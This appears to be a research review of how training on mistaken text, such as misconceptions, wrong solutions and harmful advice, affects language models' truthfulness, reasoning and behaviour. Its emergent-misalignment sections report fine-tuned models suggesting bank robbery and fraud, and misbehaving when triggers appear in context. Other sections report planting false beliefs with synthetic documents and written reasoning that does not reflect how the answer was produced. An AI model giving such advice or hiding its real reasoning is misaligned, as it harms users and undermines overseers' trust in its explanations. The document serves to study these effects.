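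Part of this comes from how Lin and colleagues chose and scored the questions. They wrote 437 of them by testing candidates on GPT-3 and discarding those it consistently answered correctly, so 58% is not its accuracy on ordinary questions. They also counted "No comment" as truthful, which helps models that say little. But the selection doesn't fully explain the trend. The team did not filter the questions against a second family of models, GPT-Neo and GPT-J, and its largest member was still 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. When the team changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones, so the question format did not cause the trend.

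The benchmark is now mainly historical evidence. It shows that models trained on web text can absorb common falsehoods, but most of the models it tested had no further training in answering questions, and the trend with size did not last. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) cites later work in which truthfulness fell and then rose again as models grew. Growth seems to have made models more likely to imitate popular errors only up to a certain size, at least on these questions. Krestnikov's models did not recover in this way when the errors were coherent, though the largest was far smaller than GPT-3 and was trained on no other text.

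### Does good writing make a claim stick?

Real explanations also differ in style, and models might use it to guess which of two conflicting texts to learn from. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and gave each two conflicting biographies, with different birth dates, birthplaces, universities, majors and employers. One version might read like a newspaper and the other like a social media post, and each version had five differently worded texts. They fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on both versions and checked which version of each fact it then assigned a higher probability.

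The newspaper version won 60.7% of the time against social media and 63.9% against novels, where 50% would mean no preference. Scientific reports did about as well as newspapers, and correctly spelled text beat misspelled text 59.5% of the time. Krestnikov's objection to pairwise tests is weak here, since each side of a comparison contained a single version of each fact. Results varied widely by type of fact. Against social media, the newspaper version won 77.6% of the time for birth dates and only 52.5% for employers.

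The preference also appeared in three other models, two of them Chinese, and was strongest in Pythia-6.9B, at 77.3%. Within the Pythia family, it grew with model size. The preference for newspapers over novels persisted even when the test sentences were written in the style of a novel.

Li and colleagues suggest that models learn which styles tend to agree with the rest of their data. To test this, they added neutrally worded biographies that matched either the newspaper or the novel version for some of the people, then measured the models' preference on the other people. The preference for newspapers disappeared when the added biographies were evenly split, and reversed when nine out of ten matched the novels. If the same thing happens in pretraining, which they did not test, models prefer formal text because it tends to agree with other text, and would still prefer it where the other text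 is wrong.

For the car this should help a little, because textbooks agree on the correct method. But it depends on the misconception being written casually. Many mistaken rationales are already well written, and a model can easily polish the rest, as with the Reddit flashcards for Olmo 3.

Later work gives only partial support to the idea that style matters. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, on 40,000 synthetic documents that all supported a false claim, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They rewrote the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all. The sources cited made no real difference to how firmly the training instilled the false claim. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect somewhat on certain tests, but that rewriting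 also made the documents more generic. Whether the documents were consistent with one another and stated the claim directly mattered much more.

This experiment differs from the biography experiment in that all of its documents agreed with each other, and any opposing evidence was already in the model from pretraining. The two results are compatible if style determines which side the model learns when both are equally common, but matters little when one side supplies nearly all of the text. That would fit the other evidence on frequency, though nobody has tested it directly.

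Something similar happens when the conflicting texts are in the prompt. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models pairs of tables with conflicting facts about fictional people, places and organisations, and named a source for each table. Most models favoured government agencies and newspapers over individuals and social media users. But when the prompt contained the social media table twice, every model switched to it, even though both copies came from the same user. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) also finds that models follow a false claim in a prompt more often when its source seems more credible. These experiments measure how trained models use text in a prompt, which may differ from what they learn from text in training.

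### Guessing who is writing

Style could also matter indirectly. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a *persona* as the set of traits, values and style that persists across one speaker's documents. Knowing the persona makes the next words easier to predict, so models trained on the web may learn to infer what kind of author wrote a text.

Joshi and colleagues propose that models separate truth from falsehood by grouping together authors who tend to be right. No author is right about everything, but these authors may write alike and agree on many facts. If so, a model can treat them as one group and answer truthfully when a prompt suggests that kind of author.

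The first evidence comes from Alpaca, an instruction-following model. Before Alpaca began answering a TruthfulQA question, a simple classifier that read the model's internal activations could predict whether the answer would be truthful. The predictions were right at most about 70% of the time, which is better than chance but far from reliable.

The researchers then fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to some of the questions and tested it on others about unrelated facts. Its truthfulness rose from 39% to 74% as scored by an automated judge, and from 32% to 58% as scored by the researchers. Training on false answers instead lowered the automated score to 10%. Since the training questions didn't contain the facts needed for the test questions, the model must have learned something more general.

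That might reflect a truthful persona, or the model might have learned to answer "no", which Joshi and colleagues point out is often right because many of the questions contain a false assumption. On a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions, training on true answers raised truthfulness only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while training on false answers lowered it to 31%. Outside the original benchmark, then, there is good evidence that a little fine-tuning can make a model less truthful, but not much evidence that it can make a model more truthful.

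The third experiment trained tiny models on equations from made-up authors. Each operator had a "true" and a "false" meaning, such as addition and subtraction. When some authors were mostly right about every operator and others mostly wrong, the models extended this to cases they had not seen, expecting an author who had been right about three operators to be right about the fourth. They did not do this when each author was right about some operators and wrong about others.

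The experiment assigned the labels "true" and "false" at random, so the models can't have learned to identify truth itself. They learned which authors agree with each other, and authors who share a misconception would form a cluster just as well.

The persona account has become more influential since then. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) places it in a line of work leading to the Persona Selection Model, which holds that a model learns many personas in pretraining and that later training selects and refines one of them as the chatbot's character. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that after just 0.22% of pretraining, Olmo 3's activations already contained directions corresponding to character traits. This supports the view that models represent personas early on, but it doesn't show that those personas determine which explanations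 a model believes. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* still calls the broader idea a hypothesis.

On this account, a model might answer 40 when the question looks like part of a physics course and 45 when it looks like a casual riddle. The model can only do this if people who average the speeds write differently from people who don't. But forum users may be more like the authors who were right about some operators and wrong about others, since someone who reliably solves equations can still average the two speeds.

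## Does training on wrong reasoning make a model reason worse?

Krestnikov's small models had to learn mathematics from the same text that contained the errors, and a false rule in half the solutions greatly reduced their accuracy. A pretrained model, by contrast, already knows some mathematics. Developers often improve its reasoning through *distillation*, training it on text written by another, usually stronger, model. They normally discard solutions that end in a wrong answer. Several teams have trained models on these rejected solutions instead, and the models still improved, sometimes nearly as much as models trained on correct ones.

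### Training on nothing but wrong answers

In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems. A program checked the final answers and marked 22,222 solutions correct and 25,778 incorrect. The researchers then fine-tuned four models separately on the correct and the incorrect solutions, and tested them on five other collections of mathematics problems. The table gives the average accuracy per attempt for models trained with the ordinary next-token loss.

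| Model | Before fine-tuning | After correct solutions | After incorrect solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.9% | 26.5% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.1% | 42.8% | 43.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1% | 39.2% | 38.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 29.2% | 26.7% |

Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different loss, which puts less weight on tokens to which the model assigns low probability. Across both sets of runs, the models trained on incorrect solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct ones, and 94.7% of their gain over the model before fine-tuning. The share of the gain is more informative, because Llama without fine-tuning already has 60% of the accuracy it reaches with correct solutions. The incorrect solutions hurt Llama the most, and with the ordinary loss it made only 79% of the gain.

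The pattern held outside mathematics. Models trained on incorrect mathematics solutions with the ordinary loss scored between 0.9 points lower and 1.6 points higher than those trained on correct ones, averaged over a broad exam, a graduate-level science test and a programming test. Changing the source of the solutions also made little difference. When Google's Gemma3-12B wrote the solutions, Qwen3-1.7B scored 22.8% on mathematics after training on correct ones and 22.2% after training on incorrect ones. The gap was larger, 46.5% against 44.4%, when Qwen3-4B learned from much longer solutions with more trial and error.

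In another experiment, the team trained Qwen3-1.7B on a mix of correct and incorrect solutions. The model scored 20.4% after training on 512 correct solutions, and 26.4% when the team added five incorrect solutions for every correct one. The benefit shrank as the number of correct solutions grew. But the mixed dataset was six times as large, and the model went through each dataset 15 times, so it also got six times as much training on the mixed one. The experiment shows that adding incorrect solutions can help when correct ones are scarce, but not that they help as much as the same number of extra correct ones.

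### Why a wrong solution can still be useful

A solution with a wrong answer can be mostly right. One of the problems is to find the product 8/4 × 12/8 × 16/12 × … × 2008/2004. Nearly everything cancels, leaving 2008/4 = 502. In an incorrect solution that Yu and colleagues print, Qwen3-4B recognises the pattern, writes out the terms and cancels them properly, but starts counting from 2 instead of 1, so it gets 503/2. A student could learn nearly as much about handling such products from this solution as from a correct one.

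A model can also reach the correct answer through bad reasoning. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) give the example of a student who must choose four courses out of six, including English and at least one of two mathematics courses. There are nine ways to do this. In one solution, a model reached nine by counting the same three selections three times. In another, it split the problem into the right cases but miscounted two of them and answered 15. A filter that checks only final answers would keep the first solution and discard the second, even though the second is better reasoned.

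Chandra and colleagues read 40 solutions by two models to see how common this is. Of the 20 with wrong answers, 13 had only minor problems. Of the 20 with correct answers, six had wrong reasoning. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the "correct" and "incorrect" sets in such experiments differ much less than one would expect from their names.

Another explanation is that models learn more easily from text that resembles what they would write themselves. Chandra and colleagues trained models on solutions by Gemma-2-27B, another Google model, and on correct solutions written by people. On GSM8K, a test of school word problems, Gemma-2-2B reached 29% after training on human solutions, 38% after training on correct model-written solutions and 40% after training on incorrect ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 39%, 58% and 59%. Each dataset had only 594 examples, and each score is the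 model's best at any point during training.

The results on harder mathematics are less dramatic, and a model's incorrect solutions don't always work better as training data than correct human ones. On the 500 competition problems in the MATH500 test, Gemma-2-2B scored 17% after training on human solutions, 19% after incorrect model-written ones (ten more problems) and 23% after correct model-written ones. Qwen2.5-1.5B already solved 53% of the problems before this training, and did slightly better with human solutions (56%) than with either kind from Gemma (52–53%).

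To test the explanation more directly, the team had Gemma-2-27B paraphrase the human solutions without changing the mathematics. Training on the paraphrases instead of the originals raised Gemma-2-2B's score from 17% to 20% and Gemma-2-9B's from 30% to 37%, the larger model's best result with any dataset. The paraphrases were slightly more predictable to the base model than the originals, but resemblance may not fully explain the gain. In the example the team prints, the paraphrase also ends with a standard line stating the final answer, which the human solution lacks. Learning to end with such a line could help a model on an automatically graded test.

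The most important explanation is probably that the models already had most of the ability they needed. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-1.7B solved only 6.9% of Yu and colleagues' test problems per attempt, but it solved 50.5% at least once in 16 attempts. Training on correct solutions raised these figures to 26.5% and 57.5%, and training on incorrect ones raised them to 25.9% and 56.1%. Some of the solves in 16 attempts are surely lucky guesses, but the fine-tuning mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, and added fairly few new ones.

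Several other results from Yu and colleagues point the same way:

- Fine-tuning the 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models only on problems they could already solve at least seven times out of eight helped about as much as using 3,000 random problems.
- Correct solutions to science questions raised the mathematics score of Qwen3-1.7B to 27.2%, slightly more than correct solutions to mathematics problems did.
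- Training Qwen3-4B on incorrect solutions made it better at the very problems that those solutions got wrong. Its accuracy on them rose from 13.1% to 34.6%.

Yu and colleagues conclude that distillation mainly teaches a model to organise what it knows into long, step-by-step solutions. That seems right for these experiments, and it would explain why the wrong answers did so little harm, since a solution can be thorough and well organised but still get a number wrong. The result on the training problems is what we would expect if the wrong answers were mostly scattered slips. A harder test would use problems on which the original model makes the same mistake every time.

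### How bad can the reasoning get?

Models don't tolerate every kind of error. Chandra and colleagues asked Gemma-2-27B to write completely flawed solutions and mixed them with its correct ones. In one problem, 24 lemons make 32 gallons of lemonade, and the task is to find how many lemons make 4 gallons. The flawed solution multiplies the ratio by the square root of the number of lemons, later divides by a cube root, and gets 9.26 instead of 3.

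Gemma-2-2B scored 12% on MATH500 before fine-tuning and 23% after fine-tuning on a mixture with no flawed solutions. The score after fine-tuning fell to 18% when a quarter of the solutions were flawed, 14% at half, 12% at three quarters and 8% when all of them were. Fine-tuning therefore gave no net improvement when three quarters of the solutions were flawed, and lowered the score when all of them were. Fine-tuning on the ordinary incorrect solutions gave a score of 19%, about the same as the mixture in which a quarter were flawed.

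Correct answers also mattered much more on a puzzle called Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Three models scored 16–21% after training on incorrect solutions and 34–38% after training on correct ones. Before training, they could barely solve these puzzles, and got none right unless the prompt contained examples. This fits the view that wrong solutions work best as training data when a model already has the skill. Countdown also leaves little room for nearly right answers, because an expression that equals 31 is of little use in learning how to reach 57.

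Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, damaged solutions in several ways to find out what a model needs from them. They started with 4,618 correct solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview, a model that writes long chains of thought, and used them to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B. The table shows the average accuracy on four sets of math problems.

| Solutions used for fine-tuning | Accuracy |
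|---|---|
| None | 56.7% |
| Correct and undamaged | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| Correct, with 50% of digits random | 64.2% |
| Correct, with 70% of digits random | 62.0% |
| Correct, with all digits random | 2.7% |
| Correct, with all steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| Correct, with all steps replaced by steps from other problems | 44.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a solution matters and its content hardly does. Fine-tuning on solutions with shuffled steps gave no benefit, even though every step came from correct reasoning. Afterward, the model began over 92% of its solutions with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider.

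The claim about content is too strong, however. The paper describes the model trained on wrong answers as only 3.2 points worse, but fine-tuning on correct solutions gained just 9.6 points, so the wrong answers eliminated a third of the gain. But most of the 3.2-point gap comes from one small test, the 2024 AIME competition, where the model solved 9 of 30 problems instead of 12. The true loss could easily be close to zero, as it was for Yu and colleagues, or considerably larger.

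### Errors that stay put and errors that spread

Random digits do surprisingly little harm because the later steps still use the correct values. *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data* (Havrilla and Iyer, 2024) compares such local errors with errors that affect later steps. Suppose a solution to the car problem says that the trip takes "120 km in 7 hours, which is 40 km/h". The 7 should be a 3, but the speed is still correct. If the solution instead says that the outward trip takes four hours rather than two, and each later step follows from the one before, the total becomes five hours instead of three and the average speed becomes 24 km/h instead of 40.

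Havrilla and Iyer fine-tuned the 410-million-parameter Pythia model on 20,000 worked examples of arithmetic or of finding the median of a list. The program that generated the examples could add errors after finishing a calculation (*static noise*) or during it (*dynamic noise*). For dynamic noise, it altered some numbers as it computed them and continued from the altered values.

The model learned ten-digit addition perfectly even when the program had scrambled 70% of the digits in every example, and it failed only at 90%. Scrambling hurt median-finding more, because its examples skipped harder operations such as dividing by two. Errors that spread to later steps did much more damage. When the program altered about 30% of the newly computed numbers, the model could no longer reliably learn when and how to halve a number to find a median, and when it altered more than half, the model failed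 at every task.

Their explanation is that if one number is wrong but the later text is correct, the earlier steps still predict what comes next, and the model can learn to ignore the wrong number. With dynamic noise, the error spreads, so the later text follows from the error instead of the problem. This seems plausible, but the two percentages aren't directly comparable. One altered number can spoil the rest of the calculation, so the same rate of dynamic noise corrupts more text. Dynamic noise also made some examples much longer.

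Havrilla and Iyer recommend removing from both pretraining and fine-tuning data any documents with errors that spread. They tested only fine-tuning and prompting, and say that pretraining remains to be studied. The evidence for their recommendation is therefore weaker for pretraining, where it would matter most for forum posts.

### Why forum mistakes may be different

These results don't show that mistaken rationales from forums are harmless. In the experiments with wrong final answers, capable models wrote the solutions, and many of their mistakes were small. Yu and colleagues warn that their conclusion applies best to local errors. Averaging the car's two speeds is not a local error, because the false premise comes at the start and determines everything that follows, as with dynamic noise. But dynamic noise is random, while this error is coherent, so a model can learn it. A shared misconception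 therefore combines the two properties that seem most harmful, and none of these fine-tuning experiments isolates it.

The rationale "both speeds count equally, so the average is 45 km/h" also has good structure in Li and colleagues' sense, because its steps are in order and each follows from the last. If structure is what the model learns, this rationale should teach it to write orderly solutions as effectively as a correct one would. But it might also teach the false rule. An average score over hundreds of test problems is a poor way to detect this, because a model could improve greatly on competition mathematics while becoming worse at average-speed problems.

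A better experiment would train a model on solutions that share one misconception, then test for that misconception separately, on problems where the false and correct rules give different answers. The control would be a model trained on an equal number of solutions with scattered errors. Krestnikov did roughly this with small models trained from scratch, and the shared misconception did much more harm than scattered errors. A pretrained model may resist the misconception because it has already learned the correct rule from other text. But models encounter forum posts mostly during pretraining, when they are still learning which rule to use.

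These experiments all score final answers, so they don't show how many of the steps are valid or reflect how the model reached the answer. They also test only reasoning, and training on wrong advice can change a model's behaviour in stranger ways.

### Wrong advice can change behaviour in unrelated subjects

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. This is called *emergent misalignment*, where "misalignment" means behavior that a model's developers or users would not want, such as encouraging crime.

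Harmful advice that looks ordinary has a similar effect to insecure code, which is a more specialized kind of mistake. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on harmful answers to innocuous questions about medicine, finance or extreme sports, all written by GPT-4o. Up to 40% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned, compared with 6% in earlier models trained on insecure code. The answers were also more coherent (99% against 67%), so the models hadn't just broken down. The effect appeared in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. The medical dataset contains 7,049 examples, according to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), and comes with a matching set of good advice as a control.

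Whether this change counts as broad depends on the definition. In a LessWrong forum discussion of *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, one reader argued that misalignment in these models doesn't spread easily between domains. The reply was that a model has generalised across subjects if it learns to recommend the wrong vitamin and then gives harmful answers to non-medical questions. Generalisation of that kind matters for this section's question even if the model doesn't become equally bad at everything.

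The experiments most relevant to plausible mistakes come from OpenAI. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues had GPT-4o generate 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance, mathematics and science. GPT-4o also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each question. The obviously wrong answers were often cartoonish, such as advice never to see a doctor. The subtly wrong ones contained more technical detail and were harder to recognise as wrong.

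The team then fine-tuned GPT-4o on each kind of answer and tested it with 44 unrelated or loosely related prompts. Wrong answers in every subject caused misalignment, and correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. This difference may not mean much, because the grader didn't count absurd or satirical answers as misaligned, and the models trained on obvious errors gave more of them. Those models were also more likely to recommend illegal actions. But the subtle errors clearly weren't safer overall, so a filter that catches only obvious nonsense would leave harmful data in.

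Wang and colleagues also mixed correct and incorrect answers, keeping the total at 6,000. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but insecure code had to make up 75% of the programming data. The health figure is close to the roughly 23% of checkable advice on BabyCenter that contradicted medical references. However, the BabyCenter posters presumably believed what they wrote, and their replies would make up a far smaller share of a huge pretraining corpus than the wrong answers did of a small fine-tuning dataset.

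### Learning to play a bad adviser

To look for an explanation inside the models, Wang and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained it on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data, picked out the features that became more active after the models were trained on wrong advice, and then strengthened or weakened those features.

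The feature with the greatest effect responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the team named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed such answers. Several other influential features involved sarcasm and satirical bad advice.

This fits the persona account that Joshi and colleagues proposed for truthfulness. Suppose a model initially assigns a 99% probability to writing as a careful adviser, who gives wrong answers 5% of the time, and 1% to writing as a malicious one, who gives them 90% of the time. If it updated these probabilities by Bayes' rule, one wrong answer would raise the probability of the malicious adviser to about 15%, and two would raise it to 77%. Fine-tuning isn't Bayesian updating, but it can similarly lower the loss by making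 the malicious character more likely, and that character would give bad advice on other subjects, such as robbing banks, as well as on brake pads.

But an honest, confused person would also write a wrong answer. In the example, adding such a person would make a wrong answer weaker evidence for the malicious adviser. GPT-4o wrote the wrong advice in these experiments because the researchers asked it to, and the text may contain hints that the errors were deliberate. Most people on forums are trying to help, so their mistakes may make a model more confused without making it malicious.

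Wang and colleagues have some evidence that the effect does not depend entirely on such hints. They also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by reinforcement learning, rewarding inaccurate answers that the model generated itself, so the training needed no deliberately bad text. The model still became misaligned, and its chain of thought sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona. However, it was learning to give answers that it could often identify as wrong, and a model learning a common misconception during pretraining might not be able to identify the error.

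Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, asked where these personas come from. They found similar features in four openly available models and searched a million web documents for the features' likely sources. The search turned up stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. This suggests that models learn the bad character mainly from stories on the web, and that fine-tuning on wrong advice brings it out.

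### Mistakes that people really made

Wang and colleagues also ran the closest available test of forum text. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 5,039 low-quality human-written answers to mathematics questions and compared the result with fine-tuning on 3,516 good human-written answers. They made the same comparison with vulnerable and secure code from real projects, and with bad and good examples from a broader collection of questions and answers. The bad examples in that collection are less relevant, because they were classed as bad for reasons such as missing context or forbidden content, not for wrong answers.

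They found no clear emergent misalignment. Some models gave misaligned answers, but these models had also become incoherent, and good human data often had the same effect. Models that remained mostly coherent gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time. The toxic persona feature, which was very active after training on synthetic wrong advice, was not very active here. Incoherence and misalignment fell when the models were trained on human text that GPT-4o had lightly rewritten, which fits Chandra and colleagues' finding that models learn more easily from text resembling their own.

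This is mildly reassuring, since it suggests that sincere mistakes don't have the same effect as deliberately bad advice. But the models became incoherent after only 5–10 training steps, so those that passed the coherence check may have learned little from the data. Wang and colleagues say that their experiments don't rule out emergent misalignment from human text. Mathematics is also perhaps the subject where a wrong answer is least likely to suggest bad intentions. A similar experiment with real but dangerous health advice would be more informative.

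### How solid is emergent misalignment?

Several teams have produced the effect of wrong advice, but later work makes its size and causes less certain. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compared models trained on secure and insecure code, and detected emergent misalignment in 6 of 23 tests after correcting for the number of tests. The effects were more severe in larger models. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also induced misalignment with narrow fine-tuning, but found it highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the data.

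The length of the training answers is one such property. Wang and colleagues found that 120 examples of secure code almost entirely removed the misalignment caused by insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* at first found a similarly quick recovery, but differences in response length explained most of it. With the lengths evened out, the models could go back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour. It is therefore risky to assume that a little good data at the end of training will always repair the damage.

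Training data may not need to contain mistakes to produce a small amount of misalignment. *Position* (2026), which argues that research on misaligned models needs stronger evidence, reports on models trained to express unusual but harmless preferences. Of the coherent answers, 5.88% counted as misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences and 4.52% after training on scatological ones. Earlier work had found about 4% after training on insecure code. If harmless data can produce similar rates, a rate of a few percent is poor evidence that a model has learned something bad from mistakes. An effect of this size can't easily account for the 40% that Turner and colleagues reported.

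*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the measured misalignment rate depends on the prompts, the model that judges the answers and the score at which an answer counts as misaligned. It also found that fine-tuning made all of its models less coherent and some of them less capable. A fine-tuned model might therefore give a wrong answer because it has lost knowledge, not because it has become less honest.

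Standard tests can also miss misalignment when wrong examples are diluted with good ones, at least in fine-tuning. For *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on insecure code mixed with examples of a helpful and harmless assistant. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, misalignment on ordinary questions stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. But the models could still misbehave when the context contained certain triggers. On some questions, this misbehaviour was most common at an intermediate proportion of insecure code.

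Developers deciding what to do with forum text will find the evidence on reasoning more useful than the evidence on misalignment. Occasional slips in otherwise sensible solutions seem to do little harm to a model that already has the relevant skill. Errors that run through a whole solution do more harm, and misconceptions shared by many writers are the main concern. The evidence for that concern comes mostly from small models trained from scratch, because the fine-tuning studies on larger models tested other kinds of error.

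### The experiments compared

| Work | Stage of training | Kind of error | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krestnikov | From scratch, 86 million parameters | Same false rule in half the solutions | 35.5% of problems solved, against 52.8% with random errors |
| Yu and colleagues | Fine-tuning, 1.7–8 billion | Wrong final answers, often from small slips | 94.7% of the gain from correct solutions |
| Chandra and colleagues | Fine-tuning, 2 billion | Wrong final answers | 19% on MATH500, against 23% with correct solutions |
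| Chandra and colleagues | Fine-tuning, 2 billion | Deliberately absurd reasoning throughout | 8% on MATH500, against 12% before training |
| Li and colleagues | Fine-tuning, 32 billion | Wrong final answers | Two thirds of the gain from correct solutions |
| Li and colleagues | Fine-tuning, 32 billion | Correct steps in random order | No gain |
| Havrilla and Iyer | Fine-tuning, 410 million | Random digits that don't affect later steps | Perfect addition with 70% of digits scrambled |
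| Havrilla and Iyer | Fine-tuning, 410 million | Random errors carried into later steps | Failure on every task at error rates above 50% |
| Turner and colleagues | Fine-tuning, from 0.5 billion | Harmful medical, financial or sports advice | Up to 40% misaligned answers on unrelated questions |
| Wang and colleagues | Fine-tuning, GPT-4o | Subtly wrong health advice | Misalignment once 25% of the data was wrong |
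| Wang and colleagues | Fine-tuning, GPT-4o | Poor mathematics answers by real people | Under 1% misaligned answers while the model stayed coherent |

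## Does it make written reasoning a less reliable account of the answer?

Fine-tuning a capable model on solutions with wrong answers often reduces its accuracy only slightly. But people also read a model's written reasoning to check an answer or find out why the model gave it, and the reasoning can become useless for these purposes even while the answers stay right. In small models trained from scratch, training on errors in the written steps can make a model stop using its steps, although it still writes them. This happens with random errors followed by a correct answer, which are unlike shared misconceptions. Commercial models also write reasoning that doesn't account for their answers, but nobody has shown that mistakes in web text are the cause, and there is more evidence for other causes.

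### Two ways to test for faithfulness

Nobody can directly observe whether a trace reflects what produced the answer, so researchers rely on substitutes. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (Wang, Alazali and Zhong, 2026) defines two.

*Consistency-based faithfulness* depends only on whether the written steps fit the written answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) gives the example of a model that calculates a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 when it should be 13, then uses 13 to work out the perimeter without mentioning the change. The perimeter is right, but following the written steps would give a different one, so something other than those steps must have produced it.

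*Intervention-based faithfulness* measures whether editing a step in a model's written reasoning, or trace, changes its answer. Suppose a trace says that a car covers 120 km in 3 hours, and a researcher changes the 3 to a 4 before the model answers. The model was using that step if its answer changes from 40 km/h to 30, but not if it stays at 40. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two possible routes to the answer, one from the question through the trace and one directly from the question. A model that takes the direct route can still write a consistent trace.

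Passing either test is different from having a valid trace, and *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) also treats validity as a separate question. A model that actually averages the car's two speeds can pass the intervention test even though its trace is invalid. The same model would fail Wang and colleagues' version of the consistency test, which requires both the step and the answer to be correct and so partly tests validity as well.

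### How random errors teach a model to ignore its steps

Wang and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, on 2 million lines of arithmetic. A typical line is

$$2 \times 9 - 19 \;\rightarrow\; 18 - 19 \;\rightarrow\; 96$$

The question has the form *a* × *b* − *c* (or + *c*). The written step is *d* − *c*, where *d* is the product of *a* and *b*, and the answer comes last. All arithmetic is modulo 97, so only the remainder after dividing by 97 is kept, and −1 becomes 96.

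The researchers then corrupted some of the lines. *Prompt noise* replaced *a* or *b* in the question with a random number. *Reasoning noise* replaced *d* in the written step, giving lines such as 2 × 9 − 19 → 50 − 19 → 96. Every line still ended with the answer to the original problem.

Suppose a question asks for 2 × 9 − 19, and the written reasoning includes the step 2 × 9 = 18. A model can learn to produce the final answer in two ways. A *stepwise* model subtracts 19 from whatever number is in the written step. A *skip-step* model works out 2 × 9 − 19 from the question and ignores the step. Both answer −1 when the step is correct. If someone changes the 18 to a 50, the stepwise model answers 31 and the skip-step model still answers −1.

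The team used one main measure for each kind of faithfulness:

$$\text{RIR}_1=\frac{\#\{\text{wrong step, right answer}\}}{\#\{\text{wrong step}\}} \qquad \text{INR}=\frac{\#\{\text{same answer after editing the step}\}}{\#\{\text{all test problems}\}}$$

The *reasoning inconsistency ratio*, RIR₁, is the share of wrong written steps that are followed by a right answer. The *interventional non-flip rate*, INR, is the share of problems where the most probable answer stays the same when *d* is replaced with a random number. Both are close to 0 for a stepwise model and close to 1 for a skip-step model.

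At each level of prompt noise, both measures stayed near zero until reasoning noise passed a critical level, then rose sharply. This critical level depended on the prompt noise and was higher than it. For example, 10% reasoning noise produced a skip-step model when prompt noise was 1%, but not when it was 10%.

The next-token loss explains why we should expect a switch. With 1% prompt noise and 10% reasoning noise, a stepwise model gets about 90% of answers right and a skip-step model about 99%. When the question and the step disagree, the step is about eleven times as likely to be the corrupted one (0.99 × 0.10 against 0.01 × 0.90). Ignoring the step therefore gives better predictions, and the loss has no term for whether the trace explains the answer.

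The loss doesn't explain why the models used their steps when the data were clean, since both methods then predict every answer perfectly. Wang and colleagues attribute this preference to *simplicity bias*, a tendency of training to find the simpler of two rules that work about equally well. Answering from the step is simpler because it takes only a subtraction, while answering from the question takes a multiplication first. This bias would also explain why models tolerate slightly more noise in the step than in the question before they switch to using the question.

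Two further experiments support this account. In the first, longer questions of the form (*a* + *b*) × *c* − *d* made the direct route harder, and models tolerated more reasoning noise before they began to skip. In the second, the simple expression came before the complicated one. On clean data, the model still computed its answer from the simple expression, even though this meant skipping the complicated one in between. The expression's simplicity therefore mattered, rather than its closeness to the answer.

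### The same model changes during training

With 1% prompt noise and 10% reasoning noise, a single model went through several phases. It learned the format within the first 1,000 training steps, then shifted from stepwise reasoning to skipping. The table shows how it handled 2 × 9 − 19 in the later phases.

| Phase | Answer after "18 − 19" | Answer after "50 − 19" | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
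| Stepwise | 96 | 31 | About 90% |
| Mixed | 96 | Any of the 97 numbers, about equally likely | About 90% |
| Skip-step | 96 | 96 | About 99% |

In the mixed phase, the model seems to detect when a step is inconsistent with the question, and its predictions become very uncertain. Wang and colleagues call this implicit self-verification. With 10% noise in both the prompts and the reasoning, the model stayed in this phase until training ended. With 10% prompt noise and 1% reasoning noise, it continued to reason step by step.

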